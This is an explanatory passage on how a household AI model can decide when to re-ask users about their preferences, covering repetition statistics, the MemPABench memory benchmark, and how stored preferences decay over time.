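Repeating a question helps less when the errors in the answers are related, so an assistant should ask in ways that make them less related. It can disguise a repeated question, as the kidney and trolley studies did, but it must change only trivial details, because new wording alone may have shifted some ratings in PluriHarms.

Disguising a repeated question works less well in a household, where Sam will notice a third question about guests however the assistant words it. Leaving time between questions is more practical, although his preference may change during a long gap. Heise's three-round method can separate such changes from errors when it uses answers from many users, but not when it uses Sam's alone.

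The gain from repeating a question depends on how stable the answer is:

| Response stability | Chance that one answer is unusual | Chance that a majority of three is | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 0.03% | 1 point |
| 86% | 14% | 5% | 9 points |
| 79% | 21% | 11% | 10 points |
| 60% | 40% | 35% | 5 points |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | None |

Repeating an obvious question wastes time. If Sam is completely torn, repeating the question may reveal that, but it won't produce a better answer. Repetition reduces error most when stability is about 79%, so close calls are worth repeating as long as the person leans one way.

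When a person likes two options almost equally, the choice may also matter little to them. If Sam barely prefers one alarm tone to another, playing the wrong one does him almost no harm, and the assistant should not ask again. Asking again is more worthwhile when his answer will become a standing rule or affects somebody else, as with guests who might wake Joel.

When researchers fit a model to many answers, each repeated question takes the place of a new one. Slips average out to some extent over 60 different kidney pairs, and new pairs reveal more about how someone weighs the features. But without any repeats, the researchers wouldn't know how reliable the answers were. In Study One, Boerstler and colleagues used six of each day's 60 pairs to check reliability, which left 90% of the questions for new information.

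### When is a stored answer good enough?

An assistant can avoid asking again by remembering earlier answers, but it has to find the right memory and recognise when it applies. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Bother Me Again?*, test this ability with MemPABench, a benchmark about how people want an assistant to treat them, for example how much it should explain and when it should act without checking first. Four simulated users, modelled on characters from television comedies, each have 14 such preferences for work and 14 for private life. The assistant has 99 sessions with each user, set over four months.

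The simulated users never state these preferences and only react to what the assistant does. In five of the 99 sessions, something goes wrong and the user changes a preference. A user might start to demand a say over messages after the assistant sends one too early. The benchmark tests these five preferences just before they change and all 28 at the end.

Li and colleagues combined four memory systems with four language models. Systems that searched past conversations for relevant passages were no better at choosing the right preference than an assistant with no memory. A system that kept its memory in files did better, but it applied preferences in contexts where they didn't belong. For example, if Marta let such an assistant write to her colleagues without checking with her first, it might do the same with her mother. Even when the right preference was available, the models had trouble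 departing from their default behavior.

This test is harder than the flat would be in one way, because the researchers block any message in which a simulated user names a preference. Marta would just tell the assistant that she wants to see messages to her mother first. The test is easier in another way, because every change follows an event the assistant has seen, while Ruth's taste in music may change over a winter without any event.

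MemPABench can check whether a stored preference is up to date only because its designers scripted the changes, so it doesn't test whether a real person's answer from four months ago still holds. The benchmark also scores how users perceive the assistant, but these users are programs. Real people's judgements, which *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tries to predict, wouldn't show whether a preference is current either, because someone may like a response that feels personal even if it relies on an outdated preference. To learn how long stored preferences stay accurate, researchers would have to ask the same people again after different intervals and compare their answers with the record.

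Without such data, a developer can only estimate how quickly a record goes out of date. Suppose a yes-or-no preference reverses with probability *h* each month, and the record is right with probability *p* at the start. After *t* months, it is right with probability

0.5 + (*p* − 0.5)(1 − 2*h*)ᵗ

| Months since the assistant asked | *h* = 1%, asked once | *h* = 1%, majority of three | *h* = 5%, asked once | *h* = 5%, majority of three |
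|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86% | 95% | 86% | 95% |
| 3 | 84% | 92% | 76% | 83% |
| 6 | 82% | 90% | 69% | 74% |
| 12 | 78% | 85% | 60% | 63% |

If preferences change quickly, most of the advantage of asking three times at the start is gone within a year, so the assistant would do better to ask once now and again in the spring. If they change slowly, the early repeats still help a year later. The rates here are invented, and the actual rate probably differs between Sam's broad values and his taste in alarm tones.

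How sure the assistant needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. If serving the wrong tea bothers Ruth three times as much as a question does, asking is worthwhile once the chance that the record is wrong exceeds a third. With a majority of three and *h* at 5%, that happens after about nine months. If opening the front door to the wrong person is 100 times as bad as a question, the limit is 1%. None of the records in the table is that reliable even on the first day, so the assistant should ask every time. But people refuse fewer dangerous requests after they have answered many harmless ones, so it should also limit how often it asks about things like tea.

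Elapsed time is only a rough guide to when an answer needs checking. If Joel leaves his early job or a fifth tenant moves in, the assistant should ask about quiet hours again, even if its record is recent. It should get the new answer before mentioning the stored one, because people often accept a false record as their own answer and tend to think first of reasons to keep an existing rule.
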